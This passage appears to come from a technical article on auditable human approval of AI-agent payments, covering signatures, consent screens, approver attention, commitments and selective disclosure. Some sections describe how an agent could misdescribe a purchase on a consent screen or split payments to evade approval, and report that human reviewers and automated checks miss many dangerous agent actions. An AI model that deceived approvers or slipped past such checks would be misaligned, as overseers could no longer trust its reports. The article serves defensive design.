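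Secret sharing suits a record key because people rarely need the key. The company, a custodian and an outside law firm might each hold one of three shares, with any two enough to open a record. The company could then lose its share without blocking an audit, and neither outsider could read the records alone. The parties would still have to agree on when to release their shares.

### If Ana says someone stole her key

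In September, Ana tells the auditor that a thief made the signature. Her security key did disappear. She last remembers having it on the morning of 10 March, a few hours before the payment. She reported it missing at 09:00 on 12 March, and the company revoked it at 09:20, meaning that the company would accept no later signatures from that key.

The company should record the date of the revocation separately from the date of the suspected theft. Certificate revocation lists in the RFC 5280 format can include both. If the company recorded only the revocation date, the auditor might accept everything signed before 09:20 on 12 March, including the thief's signatures. If the company treated the key as invalid from the beginning, it would reject years of genuine approvals.

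The company finds a travel claim that Ana approved with the same device at 16:10 on 10 March. She agrees that this signature was hers, so the theft must have happened later. The auditor can now sort the disputed signatures by the earliest time for which she has *outside* evidence that they existed:

| Earliest outside evidence | What follows |
|---|---|
| Before 16:10 on 10 March | The signature came before the theft, though someone may have borrowed the device |
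| Between 16:10 on 10 March and 09:20 on 12 March | Ana or the thief could have signed |
| After 09:20 on 12 March | It may be a forgery with an earlier date |
| None | Nobody can tell from the signature when it was made |

In the last case, Schrock requires software to report "indeterminate" rather than infer the time from the receipt. The treasury payment is in the first row if its signature was in the batch the company sent for time-stamping at 15:00 that day. If so, the thief could not have made the signature two days later and backdated it.

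Ana might then say that someone took her security key at lunch and returned it before 16:10. The UV flag shows that this person would also have needed her PIN or fingerprint. Suppose the counter in the signed data was 41 for an approval that morning, 42 for the disputed payment and 43 for the travel claim. If someone had copied the key, the original device would probably have used 42 for the travel claim, so the sequence suggests that one device made all three signatures. This test doesn't work for devices that leave the counter at zero. Door records and the laptop's location might show whether Ana was at her desk. None of this rules out the possibility that an assistant who knew her PIN used the key.

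Cryptography can't determine who bears the burden of proof, and Schrock leaves legal non-repudiation outside the protocol. Under eIDAS, a *qualified* signature, which requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Under German civil procedure, the court treats a verified qualified signature as authentic unless facts raise serious doubt, so the burden falls largely on the person who denies signing. An ordinary YubiKey signature doesn't have this status, so a court would weigh it with the other evidence.

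EU payment law is more favourable to the person who denies the transaction. If a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive requires the provider to prove that it authenticated the payment correctly. The provider's record that someone used the customer's card or key is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. Business customers can agree to different terms, and the rule covers only disputes with a payment provider, so it would not apply to a dispute between Ana and her employer.

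Ana's company should therefore agree on rules with its approvers in advance, including how quickly they must report a missing key and who is responsible for approvals made before the report. Otherwise an approver who regrets a payment could falsely report her key missing. The timing of Ana's report counts in her favour if nobody had yet questioned the payment on 12 March. If she had first mentioned a theft in September, after learning that the supplier was a fraud, the auditor would have had good reason to doubt her.

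## What the approver was shown and how closely they looked

Suppose Ana had instead told the auditor in September that she touched the security key herself, but that her screen showed 240,000 euros. Her signature on the 2.4 million euro payment would still be valid, because the key signed a hash and has no screen where she could have checked the amount.

An approver can also sign the wrong thing when the screen is accurate. The screen may have left out a fact that would have changed her mind, she may not have read it, or someone may have pressured her to agree. The signature is valid in every case, so the auditor has to look for other evidence.

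### When the screen and the signature disagree

Schrock says the gravest risk in the EMILIA protocol is that whoever controls the screen can collect a genuine signature on an action the approver misunderstood. A forged approval prompt has the same effect. The draft therefore requires the signing software to build the on-screen text from the exact data it hashes, never from a separate description.

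Until version 10, the draft treated a receipt as proof that the software had done so. Arun Thallapelly, who wrote a related draft, pointed out that nobody can check this afterwards unless the evidence includes the displayed text. Schrock then added optional "presentation evidence", which a company's policy can make compulsory. Schrock (2026), in *Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts*, describes how to produce it. For Ana's payment it would work like this:

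1. The software reads a fixed list of fields from the payment description, such as the target, amount and currency, and writes a labelled line for each. It can't use the clock, the language settings or anything else that differs between computers.
2. It hashes these lines and puts the result into the authorisation context as the display hash.
3. Ana's device signs the context, so her signature covers the display hash too.
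4. In September, the auditor produces the lines again from the signed payment description and compares the hashes.

The software must also neutralise characters that could disguise a value, such as those that reverse the order of the text, and refuse to display anything it can't show safely. It can sign a separate statement that it displayed these lines for this payment. The auditor should accept that statement only if it is signed with a key she already trusts, not one that arrives with the company's records.

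| Ana's screen showed | The software hashed | Result of the auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400,000 euros | "2,400,000" | Passes |
| 240,000 euros | "240,000" | Fails, because the signed payment is for 2,400,000 |
| 240,000 euros | "2,400,000" | Passes, although Ana was deceived |
| Unknown | Nothing | No evidence either way |

The display hash detects faulty software that takes its text from the wrong place, but not software that deliberately shows one amount and hashes another. Schrock concedes that this attack can remain "cheap and scalable".

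### Screens that the agent does not control

The trusted surface in AP2, which shows the consent screen, must run on ordinary, predictable code and can't pass any of its work to a language model. If an agent drew its own consent screen, it could misdescribe the purchase to the person approving it.

The agent still supplies the content. In an example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent sends the user's wallet two objects. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, which offers a rabbit for 150 dollars. The other contains the mandates, with the amount written as 15000 and a hash of the merchant's order. The confirmation screen is supposed to show the user what the mandates contain, but the document gives no step for checking that the two objects agree. A wallet that didn't check this could show the rabbit while the user signed for something else.

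The merchant and the payment companies also have to trust whoever vouches for the surface. If the agent's own supplier does this, the surface can be part of the same app as the agent. AP2 says mandates and receipts that pass its dispute checks can serve as evidence of what the user saw. That claim seems too strong, because the checks establish what someone signed, and the user saw the same thing only if the surface worked properly.

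A second device makes it harder to deceive the approver, because an attacker would have to alter what both screens show. For the most serious actions, Schrock requires the amount and the payee to appear on another screen, with text that doesn't come from whoever runs the approval service. For example, the payment gateway could send the details to Ana's phone over a separate channel. The company also runs the gateway, so if the auditor distrusts the company, a message from the bank is better evidence.

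Android Protected Confirmation, available on supported devices since Android 9, shows a short text in a part of the phone that ordinary apps can't reach. As Schrock warns, an app can attach extra data that the user never sees, so the auditor has to check that the displayed text included the amount and the account.

EU law requires something similar for many electronic payments. The "dynamic linking" rule in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be valid only for that amount and payee, so changing either invalidates it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering. If the payer uses a phone or another general-purpose device, the bank's safeguards must include a separate secure environment and a way to ensure that nobody has altered the software.

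The code covers two facts, whereas Ana's action digest covers the whole payment. According to a question put to the European Banking Authority, some bank devices accept only digits, so they can't calculate a code over a full IBAN, which also contains letters. The rule also doesn't require a code that outsiders can check, so the auditor might have to trust the bank. Ana's bank may not have to apply the rule, because Article 17 exempts payment processes reserved for businesses if the authorities are satisfied that those processes are at least as secure.

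### An accurate screen that leaves something out

Suppose the screen showed the right amount, supplier and account, but not that the supplier had changed its account four days earlier. Ana might have called the supplier if she had known. The display hash would still match, because the renderer shows only the fields its designer chose.

Batch payments have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the EBA says the code must be linked to every payee in a batch, but the payer need only be able to check the list "should the payer wish to do so". A screen could show the total for 200 suppliers and a button that opens the list. The code would be linked to all 200 payees, including any the payer never looked at.

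The renderer will also display a false description exactly as signed, such as one that pairs the real supplier's name with a fraudster's account number. Banks can catch this by checking whether the name matches the account. Euro-area banks have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Companies should show the result to the approver and keep it in the approval record.

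The agent's stated reason for asking can add some context. Schrock's draft provides six categories of reason, including "novelty" for an unprecedented action or a new business partner, but the agent chooses the category. If a payment needs several approvers, a dishonest company could give each a different reason. The draft forbids this, but software written before the rule would still accept the receipt.

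An omission is fairly easy to prove later if the record contains the displayed text. The auditor can compare that text with what the company knew at 14:03 and ask why the change of account was missing.

### How often people notice a dangerous request

Finding out whether Ana read the screen is much harder. The best recent numbers come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs many commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

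A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they pay more attention to some questions than to others. But people may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

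These results suggest that an approval in such a setting is very weak evidence that the command was safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they approved harmless ones at the usual 97%, they were only about 1.12 times as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one.

The experiment has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, while Ana is responsible for 2.4 million euros. Anthropic also used the results to justify changing its product so that an automated check now approves most actions by default. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Tiredness may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who click through quickly may also see more requests. Even so, a finance director who approves dozens of payments a day shouldn't assume she would do much better.

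### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets in Israel, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and sources said officers often checked only that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own rules.

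If the system had reliably recorded when an officer opened each file and when he approved it, an inquiry could see whether 20 seconds was typical or one man's experience. But a short final check would still fit the military's account if another analyst had spent an hour on the same person the day before, so the inquiry would need records of every stage, including what each analyst consulted. The attack records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed start too late to include the decisions about who to put on the list.

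### Can the remedies be performed without thought?

A company can record how long approvers take, plant test cases among real requests, ask them to explain their decisions, or send fewer requests. Approvers can comply with most of these measures without paying more attention.

**Review time.** Schrock recommends tracking how long approvers take to sign, because almost immediate signatures suggest that nobody looked. Ana's request was issued at 14:02:50 and she signed at 14:03:20, so she had at most 30 seconds with it. That is enough time to read one payment but not a list of 200 suppliers. A short time can mislead, though, if she had already studied the invoice that morning. A long time is much weaker evidence, since she could have left the window open while doing something else. A compulsory waiting period would make every approval look careful without making anyone read.

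**Planted test cases** are the hardest to fake, because the approver has to notice something wrong. Schrock suggests drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the screen and the action don't match. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each person one such test, but a company needs many more to judge Ana individually. Someone who notices only 74% of bad requests still has about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. The company could also make the tests too easy, or repeat them until she recognises them, so the auditor should see the tests as well as the scores. The gateway must refuse every test payment, even if Ana signs it. A good score shows that she is usually attentive, but it can't show that she was attentive at 14:03 on 10 March.

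**Stated reasons.** If Ana has to type why she approved, she can paste "invoice checked" every time or have a language model write something more convincing. Asking her for a fact that isn't on the screen, such as a number from the supplier's original contract, is more useful because a wrong answer shows that she didn't check. A right answer still doesn't show that she found the number herself.

Schrock says the protocol is only for rare, high-risk actions and that companies should handle frequent ones with rules such as spending thresholds. Anthropic's experiment supports limiting requests, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But they missed about 83% even near the start, so limiting requests isn't enough. Users who get too many requests also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission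 checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Fewer requests also mean that a person approves fewer actions. When an automated check lets a command through, an auditor has no human approval of that command to verify. The check may also be wrong about what the user has allowed. In an earlier test by Anthropic on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

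Refusal rates can help the auditor judge the approval process as a whole. If Ana has approved 900 payments and refused none, either earlier checks removed every bad one or her approval is a formality. But once she knows the company counts refusals, she can refuse an occasional harmless payment to look careful.

Combining planted tests with a small number of requests seems the most promising approach, because having few requests gives Ana time to look closely and the tests measure whether she does. Review times are better for exposing careless approvals than for confirming careful ones, and typed reasons add little unless someone can check them.

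### Approval under pressure

Ana might have read everything and signed because the chief executive pressured her. The PIN, the touch and the signature would be the same as if she had signed freely. Requiring a second approver makes coercion harder, but one executive may be able to pressure two subordinates. Schrock says the protocol can't prevent a coerced approval, although a signed record may make one easier to investigate.

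Some of the protocol's protections can add to the pressure. For example, an impatient manager can point to the 15-minute limit on Ana's request as a deadline. The company should let her ask for a new request without explaining the delay.

Some alarm systems accept a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently calls for help. An approval system could do the same and have the gateway hold the payment. This might help against a stranger with a weapon, but a chief executive who is coercing the approver and knows about the second PIN could watch which one she types. It also works only if the alert goes to someone the executive doesn't control.

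If Ana faces ordinary workplace pressure, she needs a way to record an objection with an outsider, such as the company's external auditor. An objection recorded on the evening of 10 March would be much more convincing than one made in September, after the fraud had come to light. Messages from the afternoon of 10 March could support her, as could evidence that the company had punished people for refusing.

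Under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, consumers could get a refund even for a payment they approved themselves, if a fraudster posing as their bank manipulated them into it. They would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) the bank would have to prove any gross negligence. The Paypers adds that the right doesn't cover romance, investment or fake police officer scams. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and the main refund rules would apply from late 2028 at the earliest. They wouldn't help Ana's company, because it isn't a consumer.

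## Sealing the record with a commitment

Ana's signature protects only the data her device signed. The approval record also includes the result of the bank's check on the supplier's name, how long she took and the limit in force that day. The company keeps the record, so between March and September somebody could change a failed name check to a passed one. If the company sends a custodian a commitment to the whole record on the afternoon of the payment, the auditor can detect such a change.

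A commitment needs two properties:

- **Binding:** nobody can open one commitment to two different records.
- **Hiding:** without the opening, the commitment reveals nothing useful about the record.

Binding protects the auditor from the company, and hiding protects the company, Ana and the supplier from a curious custodian or anyone who breaks into the custodian's database.

Cryptographers define hiding with a game. An attacker writes two records, A and B, the company seals one of them, and the attacker guesses which. *Automatic Teller Machines for Offline E-cash* (2026) measures success by how much more often the attacker answers "B" when the sealed record is B than when it is A. An attacker who guesses blindly scores zero. A plain hash fails completely, because the attacker can hash both records and see which hash matches the company's.

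### The salted hash

The usual remedy is to hash the record together with a salt. If *m* is the record, *r* a random 256-bit salt and *H* a hash function such as SHA-256, the commitment is

*C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

1. **Commit.** The company converts the record to a standard form, picks a new *r* and calculates *C*.
2. **Store.** It sends *C* to the custodian, which notes the time of arrival. The company keeps *r* and *m*.
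3. **Open.** In September, the company gives *r* and *m* to the auditor.
4. **Check.** The auditor gets *C* from the custodian, hashes *r* ‖ *m* herself and compares the two values.

To cheat, the company would need a collision, which is a different record and salt with the same hash. The best general method known takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256, or roughly 10²² years at a billion attempts a second.

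The auditor must require the salt to be exactly 256 bits long. Otherwise the company could move the boundary between salt and record. If a record began with "12400000", the company could claim that the "1" was the end of the salt and that the amount was 2,400,000 instead of 12,400,000.

In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use nearly the same formula to seal private files for audits. They put a fixed label in front of the salt, which stops anyone from passing off a hash made for another purpose as a commitment. They point out that hiding needs a stronger assumption than binding. Binding requires only that nobody can find collisions. But a hash function could resist collisions and still copy part of the record into its output, so for hiding they assume that the function behaves like a random one and that the salt stays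 secret.

### Pedersen's commitment

A Pedersen commitment uses powers instead of a hash:

*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public numbers, *m* is the value to seal and *r* is random. For example, suppose *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and the company keeps only remainders after division by 23. To seal the value 5 with *r* = 4, it calculates 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16.

The custodian can't learn the value from 16, however powerful its computers are, because every value from 0 to 10 has exactly one *r* in the same range that gives 16. For example, 2⁶ × 3⁸ also leaves 16, so the sealed value could be 6.

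To cheat, the company would have to find this second opening. That is easy for anyone who knows that 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, and so knows how to write *h* as a power of *g*. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding this power is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which uses commitments to seal measurements of how an author writes, gives a short proof that anyone with two different openings of one commitment can calculate this power, so a company that could cheat could also solve the discrete logarithm problem.

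If the company chooses *g* and *h* freely, it could pick a secret exponent *x*, set *h* = *g*ˣ, and then open any of its commitments to any value. The auditor should therefore require an *h* that comes from a public procedure, such as hashing an agreed phrase.

A Pedersen commitment guarantees hiding absolutely, but its binding depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The salted hash guarantees neither property absolutely. No scheme can guarantee both absolutely, because absolute hiding requires every possible record to have an opening that fits *C*, and a computer with unlimited power could then find openings for two different records.

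Multiplying the Pedersen commitments to thirty payments gives a commitment to their total, so the company could prove the total without revealing the individual amounts. The total might help expose an agent that splits one large payment to avoid approval. The company would also have to prove that no amount is negative, since a false entry of minus two million would hide two million of spending.

An approval record is much too long to use as *m*, so the company would have to seal its hash, and binding would then also depend on the hash function. For a single record that the company will open in full, the salted hash is simpler and is sufficient.

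### How quickly an outsider can guess

Suppose the company leaves out the salt, and an outsider knows the format and everything in the record except a few details. The outsider can hash every possibility until one matches:

| What the outsider doesn't know | Possible records | Time at a billion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| An amount below 10 million whole euros | 10 million | 0.01 seconds |
| The amount, and which of 50,000 payees | 500 billion | 500 seconds |
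| The amount, the payee, and the second of the day when the agent asked | 43 quadrillion | 500 days |
| The amount and a 256-bit salt | About 10⁸⁴ | More than 10⁶⁷ years |

A thousand machines would reduce the 500 days to half a day. An approval record may contain random numbers that make guessing harder, but those numbers often appear in other logs too. Gubrud and Altmann did not need a salt because nobody can guess every pixel of a video.

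Even when data is impractical to guess, plain hashes reveal which entries are identical. If the company hashed each supplier's account number without a salt, the custodian could see which payments went to the same account. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) acknowledges a related gap. Its formal model requires randomised commitments to an agent's identity, but the identifier in its proof of concept is not randomised.

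The salt protects a record only while the salt is secret, so the company can't send it to the custodian along with *C*. Each record also needs its own salt, or opening one record would help outsiders guess the others. Karamuk and colleagues' software derives all the salts for a set of files from one secret. This saves storage, but anyone who steals the secret can start guessing the contents of every file in the set.

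### AP2's rule on signatures

A payment company might try this kind of guessing on a purchase made under AP2. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies that the credential provider sees the seller, the price and a hash of the signed order, but not the goods. Ana's laptop purchase from Bitwerk costs 8,940 euros. If only a few combinations in Bitwerk's catalogue cost exactly that much, the provider could test each one against the hash.

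AP2 relies on the merchant's signature to prevent this, because the hash covers both the order and the signature. In ordinary ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the merchant uses a new random number for every signature, so signing the same order twice gives two different signatures and two different hashes. Ed25519, another common scheme, is deterministic, so the same key and order always produce the same signature. AP2's specification therefore tells merchants to use a scheme such as ECDSA rather than a deterministic one such as Ed25519.

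AP2's wording doesn't guarantee randomness. RFC 6979 describes a deterministic form of ECDSA, in which the software calculates the normally random number from the private key and the message. Both methods produce signatures in the same format, so a recipient can't tell from a single signature which method the merchant used. A software package listed on Socket, a site about package security, follows AP2's wording by refusing Ed25519, but checking the scheme's name won't catch a merchant that uses deterministic ECDSA.

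Even if the merchant's signature is deterministic, the credential provider can't easily find the order by guessing. To hash a guess, it needs the merchant's signature on that guess, which it can't calculate without the merchant's private key. It would have to get the merchant to sign every guess.

Some merchants would do so automatically. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping that works with AP2, requires merchants to sign the order details they return at checkout. The credential provider could put six Model B laptops in a basket, receive Bitwerk's signed order and compare its hash with the one in Ana's mandate. With a deterministic signature, the hashes would match if the two orders were identical.

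A unique order number prevents the match, because Bitwerk would give the new basket a different number. The sample order in AP2's documentation has a long order number, and UCP requires an identifier for every checkout. A random number is safer than a counter, because someone who later stole Bitwerk's key could sign guesses with every likely counter value.

The signature must also stay as secret as the order. Anyone who obtained the signature alone could use Bitwerk's public key to test guesses about the order, even if Bitwerk had used randomised ECDSA.

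AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* words the rule differently, allowing a deterministic scheme if the order contains a sufficiently unpredictable salt. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* calls AP2 "internally inconsistent" on this point and notes an open proposal to settle on the second wording. That would be better, because a random 256-bit field in the order prevents anyone from guessing the order's contents, whichever signature scheme the merchant uses.

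### Sealing two stories

Binding stops the company from opening one commitment in two ways, but the company can still make two commitments. Suppose that on 10 March it seals two records of the same payment, each in its own commitment. In record A, the name check passed, so Ana had no warning. In record B, the check failed and Ana approved the payment anyway. Ana's signature doesn't cover the name check, so it fits both records. In September, the company opens whichever commitment suits it and never mentions the other.

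If the company sends two commitments for the same payment, the custodian can't tell, because each looks like a random number. To prevent this, the company should have to send the payment's number with each commitment, and the custodian should refuse a second commitment for that number. If the company later finds an honest mistake, it can seal a correction under a new number that refers to the old one.

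The company could still seal record B under an invented payment number. The auditor should therefore compare the custodian's list of numbers with the payment numbers on the bank statement. If a sealed number has no matching payment, the company should have to open that record as well.

Karamuk and colleagues apply a similar rule to audits that open a random sample of sealed files. Each commitment has a name made up of the company's public key, a series and a number. Several independent servers each accept only one commitment per name, and the auditor decides in advance which servers must confirm it. If at least one of those servers is honest, the company can't get all of them to confirm two different commitments under the same name.

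Their calculations show how much a company could gain without the rule. Suppose it seals 1,000 files, ten of which are bad, and a public random number then selects 100 to open. The probability that the sample misses all ten bad files is about 0.35. If the company secretly seals five versions of the set, perhaps with different salts, and reveals only the version whose sample looks best, that probability rises to 0.88.

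If the company gets an unwelcome result, it might also blame a server failure and start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor ask the servers directly what they received. If any server has a commitment under the old name, that commitment counts. This rule can also make an honest company fail the audit if one server really does fail.

The system has been tested on local servers but not yet measured in a real deployment. Its rule also depends on knowing who is behind each key, because anyone can create a new key and begin a new series. The custodian should therefore tie the numbering to Ana's company rather than to whichever key the company uses that day.

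### Lost salts and ageing hash functions

If the company loses the salt, even a perfect copy of Ana's record can't be checked against the commitment, because nobody can find a random 256-bit number by trial and error. A dishonest company could also claim to have lost the salt, or could have sent the custodian 256 random bits that weren't a commitment to any record. Karamuk and colleagues count a selected file without an opening as a failure, and the auditor should do the same unless an outsider can confirm the company's explanation.

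The company should therefore back up both the record and the salt, exactly as it hashed them. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* likewise expects companies to keep the encoded mandates and the data that opens their hidden fields, in case of disputes.

Hash functions also become less secure as attacks improve. Researchers published collisions for MD5, once a standard choice, in 2004, and for its successor SHA-1 in 2017. Old commitments can still be good evidence, because the company can exploit a collision only if it prepares both records before it sends *C*. If a custodian has held a SHA-1 commitment since 2005, the company would have to find a second record that matches a fixed value, which is much harder and which nobody has done for SHA-1. A SHA-1 commitment made today would be poor evidence, because the company could have prepared two records in advance. The auditor therefore needs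 reliable evidence of when the company made the commitment.

A company that keeps records for decades should renew its commitments before anyone breaks the old hash function. If *H*₂ is a newer function, *r*₂ a new salt and *T* the original time-stamp, the company calculates

*C*₂ = *H*₂(*r*₂ ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *C* ‖ *T*)

and has an outside service time-stamp *C*₂. Suppose it does this in 2035 and an auditor arrives in 2045, after someone has broken the old function. She checks that the record fits both commitments. The new one proves that the company had this record in 2035, when nobody could yet have fitted a false record to *C*.

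The company has to hash the whole record again. If it hashed only *C* and *T*, the new time-stamp would prove that *C* is old but not which record *C* sealed. When only the signature on the time-stamp is ageing, a new time-stamp on the old one is enough. RFC 4998, a standard for long-term evidence, describes both kinds of renewal.

### What quantum computers would change

A large quantum computer would affect these schemes differently. *Lattice-based extended withdrawability* (2026) uses a third kind of commitment, whose security depends on the difficulty of problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently either.

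| Scheme | Hiding | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash, 256 bits | Holds; finding the salt still takes about 2¹²⁸ steps | Holds with a smaller margin |
| Pedersen | Holds absolutely | Fails, because the machine can solve the discrete logarithm problem |
| Lattice commitment | Expected to hold | Expected to hold |

In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) uses the longer SHA-512 hash as a cautious choice for records that must last, but does not consider SHA-256 unsuitable today. SHA-512 adds little overhead, so a company that expects to keep records for decades has little reason to avoid it.

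Once binding fails, a company can replace any record that it hasn't yet opened, but not one that an auditor has already checked. A failure of hiding is worse in one respect, because anyone who copied the commitments years earlier can then try to recover the values in them. So Pedersen's scheme suits values that must stay secret forever but that the company will have to prove within a few years.

Quantum computers would also let attackers forge signatures such as ECDSA and Ed25519. If the company sealed a record containing Ana's signature with a salted hash in 2026, and the outside time-stamp is still reliable, the auditor can rule out a later quantum forgery. An elliptic-curve signature can therefore remain useful long after people stop trusting new ones.

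### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, though not when a company needs the data for a legal duty or a legal claim. Erasure is difficult if each log entry includes the hash of the one before, because deleting Ana's entry would break the chain in the same way as deleting evidence of fraud.

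The company can avoid this by encrypting each record and its salt with a separate key and putting only the commitment in the chain. To erase a record, the company destroys every copy of its key. The commitment stays, so the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can read the record or test guesses about it.

The "crypto-erasure" feature in Kodathala's aiAuthZ works differently. When a record has passed its retention period, the software deletes the encrypted contents, marks the row as redacted and logs the deletion. The chain stays intact because its hashes cover digests of the contents, not the encrypted text.

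This clears the live database, but one master key encrypts everything, so anyone with that key and an old backup can still read the "erased" messages. Destroying the master key would prevent this, but it would also make every other record unreadable. The digests also stay in the chain, and Kodathala describes no salt for them, so an outsider with access to the log could confirm a short message such as "yes, pay it" by hashing likely phrases. Kodathala's statement that the contents become unrecoverable is therefore too strong. A separate key and a secret salt for each record would solve both problems.

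Names and account numbers must also be inside the sealed record, because destroying a key doesn't hide a name that the log shows in plain text. Whether the remaining commitment still counts as personal data is a legal question, but the company has a much better case that it doesn't if the salt is gone.

The company can't prove that it destroyed the last copy of a key. Once every copy is gone, it can't use the record to prove that Ana approved the payment, so it should keep records at least until the deadline for challenges has passed. The log should show who ordered each erasure, when, and under which rule. The auditor would have good reason to treat Ana's record as missing evidence if the company destroyed the key the day after she first wrote to them.

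## Opening part of a sealed record

When the auditor arrives in September, the company may not be free to show her everything. Suppose its contract with the supplier is confidential, and that Ana's approval record has these eight fields:

| No. | Field | Content | May the auditor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name | Ana Ruiz | Yes |
| 2 | Role | Finance director | Yes |
| 3 | Action type | Payment | Yes |
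| 4 | Payee | The supplier | No |
| 5 | Amount | 2,400,000 euros | Yes |
| 6 | Reason | A note that Ana typed | No |
| 7 | Digest of the screen | A hash of the text she saw | No |
| 8 | Time | 14:03:20 on 10 March | Yes |

The company also has to withhold the digest of the screen, because the screen showed the payee. If the auditor knows the rest of the text, she can find the payee by checking guesses against the digest.

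To withhold any part of the record, the company has to hash all eight fields separately before sealing it. A state that wants to hide part of an attack record has to hash its fields separately for the same reason.

### A signed list of hashes

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), published by the IETF as RFC 9901, defines a standard way to do this, called SD-JWT. An issuer signs the data, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks the parts that the holder reveals. Here Ana should be the issuer, so that the auditor can check Ana's signature and not just the company's.

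On 10 March, the process would go like this:

1. For each field, the software picks a new salt, with at least 128 random bits recommended. It writes the salt, the field's name and its value as one piece of text, for example `["k7Qw...", "amount", "2400000.00"]`. This text is called a disclosure.
2. It hashes each of the eight disclosures.
3. It shuffles the hashes into a list, so that their order reveals nothing.
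4. Ana's device signs the list.
5. The gateway receives all eight disclosures and compares them with the payment. The company then stores them with the signed list.

In September, the company sends the auditor the signed list and the disclosures for name, role, action type, amount and time. The auditor's software checks Ana's signature and confirms that the key is Ana's. It then hashes the five disclosures and looks for each result in the list. If one is missing, it rejects everything. Otherwise it produces a record with five fields and ignores the three remaining hashes.

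If the company changes the amount to 240,000, the new hash won't be in the list. The salts stop the auditor from guessing the payee, and she doesn't learn the names of the hidden fields either.

Two recipients can still combine the fields they were shown. Suppose the company shows a tax inspector the payee but not the amount. The inspector and the auditor have the same signed list, so they can tell that their fragments belong to the same payment. Fett and colleagues suggest issuing several copies with fresh salts and giving each recipient a different one. Ana would have to sign all the copies in March, and they would help only if the revealed fields didn't include something that links them, such as an exact time.

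### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree replaces the list with a single hash. The company hashes each field with its own salt to get *h*₁ to *h*₈, then keeps combining the results in pairs:

- *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈
- *h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄), and likewise *h*₅₆₇₈
- root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

Ana's device signs the root, and a custodian can keep a copy. To prove only the amount, field 5, the company reveals that field with its salt and adds three hashes: *h*₆, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄. The auditor then does the following:

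1. She hashes the amount and its salt to get *h*₅.
2. She combines *h*₅ with *h*₆ to get *h*₅₆.
3. She combines *h*₅₆ with *h*₇₈ to get *h*₅₆₇₈.
4. She combines *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the root that Ana signed.

The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof is 96 bytes. The company would have to find a hash collision to pass off a different amount.

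Revealing all five permitted fields also takes three extra hashes, *h*₄, *h*₆ and *h*₇, because the auditor can compute the other hashes. The SD-JWT list needs all eight hashes (256 bytes). The difference hardly matters for one record, but in a tree with a million entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes (640 bytes), while a full list would take 32 megabytes.

The tree still needs salts, because the proof for the amount reveals *h*₆, the hash of Ana's reason. The software should also label fields and pairs differently before hashing them. Otherwise the company could present two joined hashes as a field.

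If everyone knows the order of the fields, the auditor can tell that the company has withheld field 4 and that field 4 is the payee. She can't tell this from the shuffled SD-JWT list.

### Proving something about two hidden numbers

Some challengers may not be allowed to see the amount either. Suppose a shareholder asks whether Ana's limit covered the payment, and the company wants to answer without revealing the limit or the amount. It can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

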